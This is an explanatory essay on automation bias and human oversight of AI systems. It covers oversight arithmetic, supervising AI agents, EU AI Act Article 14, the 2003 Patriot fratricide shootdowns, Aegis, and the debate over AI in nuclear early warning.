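If the AI's accuracy is *a*, and the overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *w* of its right answers, then joint accuracy is *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. Oversight improves accuracy when *w* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*. If the AI improves from 95% to 99% accuracy and the overseer still corrects 40% of its errors, the share of right answers the overseer can override before oversight reduces accuracy falls from 2.1% to 0.4%. An overseer who improved accuracy with a weaker AI may therefore reduce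 it with a better one, even if they are no worse at the job.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If each AI error does three times as much harm as a wrongful override, the limit in the 95% case rises to about 6.3%, and the overseer who overrides 3% is worth having. An organization can also send people only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which the AI answered only 46 correctly. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 and did not significantly change it on the other 76. The paper treats this as a sign of over-reliance, but people did no worse on the 76 than without help.

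Sorting cases by confidence also carries a risk, because the AI will make some errors with high confidence. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people generally gave AI predictions too little weight, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Displaying confidence, as Wickens and colleagues recommended, could therefore help people find low-confidence errors but make them more likely to miss high-confidence ones.

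### Supervising AI agents

In all of these experiments, a person considered one question and one recommendation at a time. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, are harder to check. Suppose an agent reads 300 supplier contracts and writes a ten-page summary of the risks. A manager may spot a claim in the summary that looks wrong, but has to go back to the contracts to find a dangerous clause that the agent overlooked. The most worrying failure in such a case is an omission error, but most of the experiments with AI advice tested only commission errors.

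Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur. If an agent takes 200 steps and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one is about 18%. Fully checking a long task takes almost as much work as doing it. It is also no longer practical for people to reach their own answer before seeing the agent's, because they would have to do the whole task. The agent's own account of what it did is a poor substitute for a full check, because it is not independent.

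*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a third arrangement, human over the loop, to human in the loop and human on the loop. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. They can supervise far more work this way, but they discover harm to individuals late. The paper recommends combining all three arrangements, with a person approving individual actions when the stakes are high, and recording the agent's actions for later review. Approval works only if there are few enough requests to consider properly, and a long run of harmless requests may encourage learned carelessness.

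A second AI could do the checking instead, but it may also defer too readily. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on assurances from the analysis tools they use.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act names automation bias in its rules for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medicine. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. Article 26 separately requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary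 competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Two people checking independently may do better than Skitka's two-person crews, who worked together.

In a 2025 paper, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised the Act's focus on awareness of automation bias. They argue that the Act places this duty mainly on providers, although over-reliance also depends on the setting in which people use a system, which the deployer largely controls. They also consider the duty hard to enforce, and ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to current research on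 how people work with AI. The warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment had a weak effect, which supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about awareness.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

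## The Patriot shootdowns and the argument about nuclear early warning

Writers on automation bias often cite two accidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US Army batteries of Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado jet in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The military calls killing one's own or allied forces by mistake fratricide. Some writers now also use the accidents to argue that officers who rely on AI to detect a nuclear missile attack may believe a false alarm. How well the accidents support that argument depends on what the people involved knew and did.

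### Patriot's two modes

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. In either mode, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a US system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to identify. Early studies that Hawley worked on found that Patriot's software handled ambiguous situations badly, and the Army advised against using automatic mode when it first fielded the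 system in 1984.

During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

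### The Tornado

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They checked it with IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which friendly aircraft answer a radio signal with a code. The Tornado didn't answer, so the crew fired in self-defence.

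The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that several failures combined. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world instead of the known Iraqi threat, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a second form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the crew knew little about what else was flying.

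Accounts differ on whether the crew or the computer fired. The engineer Mary Cummings, in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), treats Patriot as level 6 automation and writes that crews had ten seconds to veto a launch and did not. The British summary omits the mode but describes the crew launching the missile after about a minute to decide whether to engage, which sounds like a decision to fire rather than a failure to veto. It also lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, but the word here means that the battery had no link of its own to headquarters, not that the computer controlled the launch.

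*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that in "some of the incidents" Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot, but it doesn't identify which. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode by saying that units could "remain" in it afterwards. The inquiry's description of a human decision deserves the most weight because the inquiry had witness statements from both British and American personnel, but the mode is still unconfirmed.

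The distinction may also have mattered less in practice than on paper. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, argues that when the machine sets the pace, a requirement for human approval can shrink to a brief chance to object.

Whoever fired, the Tornado shootdown is an imperfect example of automation bias, because a commission error requires available information that contradicts the machine, and this crew had little. Their independent check agreed with the computer because of a broken transponder. They could have waited, and the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have risked their lives if the missile was real, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that they had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according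 to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile on April 2 that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but he either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure what that meant, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, its own seeker switched on, and it hit an F/A-18 that was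 close by.

If Hawley is right, the director misunderstood what state the machine was in and did not mean to fire, so he was not following a recommendation to fire. The standby rule had put a person back in the loop, but he didn't realise that his order would count as the approval. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the missile in flight. That failure would be closer to complacency. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight.

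The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different account from Central Command. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, and then a second battery made it too. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers also broke launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

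In a third version, Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This account comes from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

Only the third version is a clear case of automation bias. In Central Command's version, people had a second report, but it came from another Patriot battery, which may have made the same mistake for the same reason. Hawley read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, but his 2017 account is partly a memoir, and Central Command published only a summary. The F/A-18 shootdown is therefore not a confirmed case of a person deferring to a machine's advice to fire.

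### Biased operators or a badly run system

Cummings places the failure at the console, while Hawley places most of it earlier. In his view, the Army trusted the system naively, trained crews through rote drills, and never accepted that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) says that the operators showed automation bias but warns against blaming them for it. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified objects, but operator training didn't include this information, so operators had little reason to look for such errors.

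The Army partly agreed in its own briefing. It said officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, listed failed identification equipment first among the shortfalls it found. The main IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The British inquiry concluded that an IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement, however much the crew trusted their computer. The equipment failure matters less in the F/A-18 case if Hawley is right that the crews were shooting at a missile that did not exist.

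The political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks for earlier causes in how the military buys and develops software, and Hawley makes a similar complaint. The Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and leaves most serious testing until development is nearly complete, when it is too late to change much. This could explain why a mode designed for nuclear war stayed in Patriot for decades and gave operators few chances to influence it, but not why the Army switched from advising against that mode to relying on it.

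These explanations are compatible, and Hawley's is better supported than most accounts of accidents, which people construct after the event. He had warned of the danger 11 years earlier, and one of the Army's investigators told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

Still, two accidents are not enough evidence that the crews trusted Patriot too much overall. US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and all but those two were against real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and no attacking missile caused damage or deaths. Crews who doubted the system more might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through.

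According to Brookings, the Army now allows crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. Since Patriot classified both aircraft it shot down in 2003 as missiles, this rule alone would not have protected them.

### The Navy's Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air defence system. Both can fire by themselves under supervision, but the Army and Navy have used this ability differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy has several sailors help identify each radar track, even when the system could do it, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might fail.

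The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse accident in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita present this as a bias against automation, but they also say that the crew did not seem to recognise what the system was showing, which is different from distrusting it.

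The comparison shows that people can use similar machines in very different ways, and that giving people more of the work does not remove the risk. It cannot show which approach is safer without data on how often each system faced an ambiguous target and how often its crew made the right decision.

Accident reports also cannot show what a crew would have decided without the machine, but an experiment can compare people's decisions with and without an aid. In a simulated military command task, Rovira and colleagues (2007) found that people made the right decision 89% of the time without an aid and 70% of the time when an aid gave them wrong advice. This is much better evidence that wrong advice causes errors than either shootdown, though no lives were at stake in the simulation.

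### The nuclear argument

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, signaled that American nuclear missiles were on their way. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real first strike would have been very unlikely to begin with only five missiles.

Oko did not use AI. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, considers what might happen if its successors did. His article belongs to a growing literature on AI and nuclear risk that includes *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security. The argument runs as follows:

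1. Developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks.
2. The system will sometimes report an attack that is not happening.
3. The officers who monitor it will tend to believe it.
4. A future officer in Petrov's position may therefore report a false alarm as a real attack.

Simulations are used because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks to learn from, although test flights and space launches do provide real data on what a rocket launch looks like. The greater difficulty is teaching a system to tell an attack from a harmless event that resembles one, because nobody can list every harmless event in advance. Horowitz adds that an adversary might hack the system or feed it misleading signals.

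Older technology also gives false alarms, as Oko showed, and an AI system might give fewer. But most of even a very accurate system's alarms can be false, because attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack at any one check is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. Over 100 million checks, it would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be for real attacks.

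Patriot crews faced a milder form of this problem. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights per engagement. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could lead the system to target a friendly aircraft.

A second sensor can help a great deal, but only if it is independent. If an independent sensor with the same error rates also reported an attack, the probability of a real attack in the example would rise from about 1% to about 91%. If the second sensor always made the same mistakes as the first, its report would add no information. According to Central Command, two Patriot batteries agreed about the F/A-18 and both were wrong, so an officer who sees two sensors agree also needs to know why they agree.

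Training officers to dismiss every alarm would also be unsafe. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack at a given check might be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The same alarm would then mean a real attack about half the time. Whether an officer trusts the system too much depends on the political situation as well as the system's accuracy.

### Whether warning officers would defer

The argument depends mostly on the claim that officers will believe the system, and the evidence for that claim is indirect. Horowitz cites the cockpit experiments and the Patriot shootdowns. Students, pilots and doctors have all followed wrong advice from machines, so there is no good reason to think warning officers are immune. But the shootdowns support the claim less than Horowitz suggests. He attributes them to false confidence in Patriot's identification of friend and foe. However, the Patriot crew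 that shot down the Tornado had little evidence that the computer was wrong, and the director in the F/A-18 case may not have meant to fire.

A warning officer's position also differs from a Patriot crew's. The crew that shot down the Tornado thought a missile was about to hit them, and they had the authority to fire. An officer like Petrov reports to other people, who may have other sources, and knows that a mistake could start a nuclear war. This should encourage more careful checking. But an officer never sees a real attack and rarely sees a false alarm, so he gets little practice at telling them apart. Learned carelessness should also develop over years of uneventful service, if the theory is right. A government that trusted its system completely might also cut the number of watch officers, or remove them all and leave nobody to doubt the alarm.

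Horowitz thinks the outcome is avoidable. Armed forces want their weapons to work and to stay under their control, so they have strong reasons to test warning systems and train operators against automation bias. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to think. He expects the bias to weaken with experience. In his model, people first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. Part of his evidence is a survey experiment he ran with Kahn, in which people's reliance on AI varied with their background in it.

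People usually learn how far to trust a machine by seeing when it is right and when it is wrong. A weather forecaster gets this feedback every day, but a nuclear warning officer may serve a whole career without seeing how the system handles a real attack. Exercises could include false alarms, and the students who saw an early failure in AutoCAMS checked more carefully afterwards. But the exercises, like the AI, would rely on simulated attacks and might miss the same unfamiliar events. Horowitz himself suggests that it could be safer for officers to trust a missile-detection system slightly less than it deserves.

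Horowitz's other reply is that a state's willingness to take the risk depends on how secure its nuclear forces are. A state with a secure second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate, can wait and check an alarm. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes has more reason to automate. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than the United States. This is a sensible account of the incentives, but AI could change them. If AI made it easier to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, states that now feel secure might no longer feel that way. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will be practical soon, and he says there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability.

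France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised in a joint 2022 paper to maintain human control over nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control their use. These commitments would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they would not prevent the accident that the argument describes, in which people make the decision based on a false alarm. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States went somewhat further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. That wording appears to cover early warning, but it does not specify what the person must check or what they must check it against.
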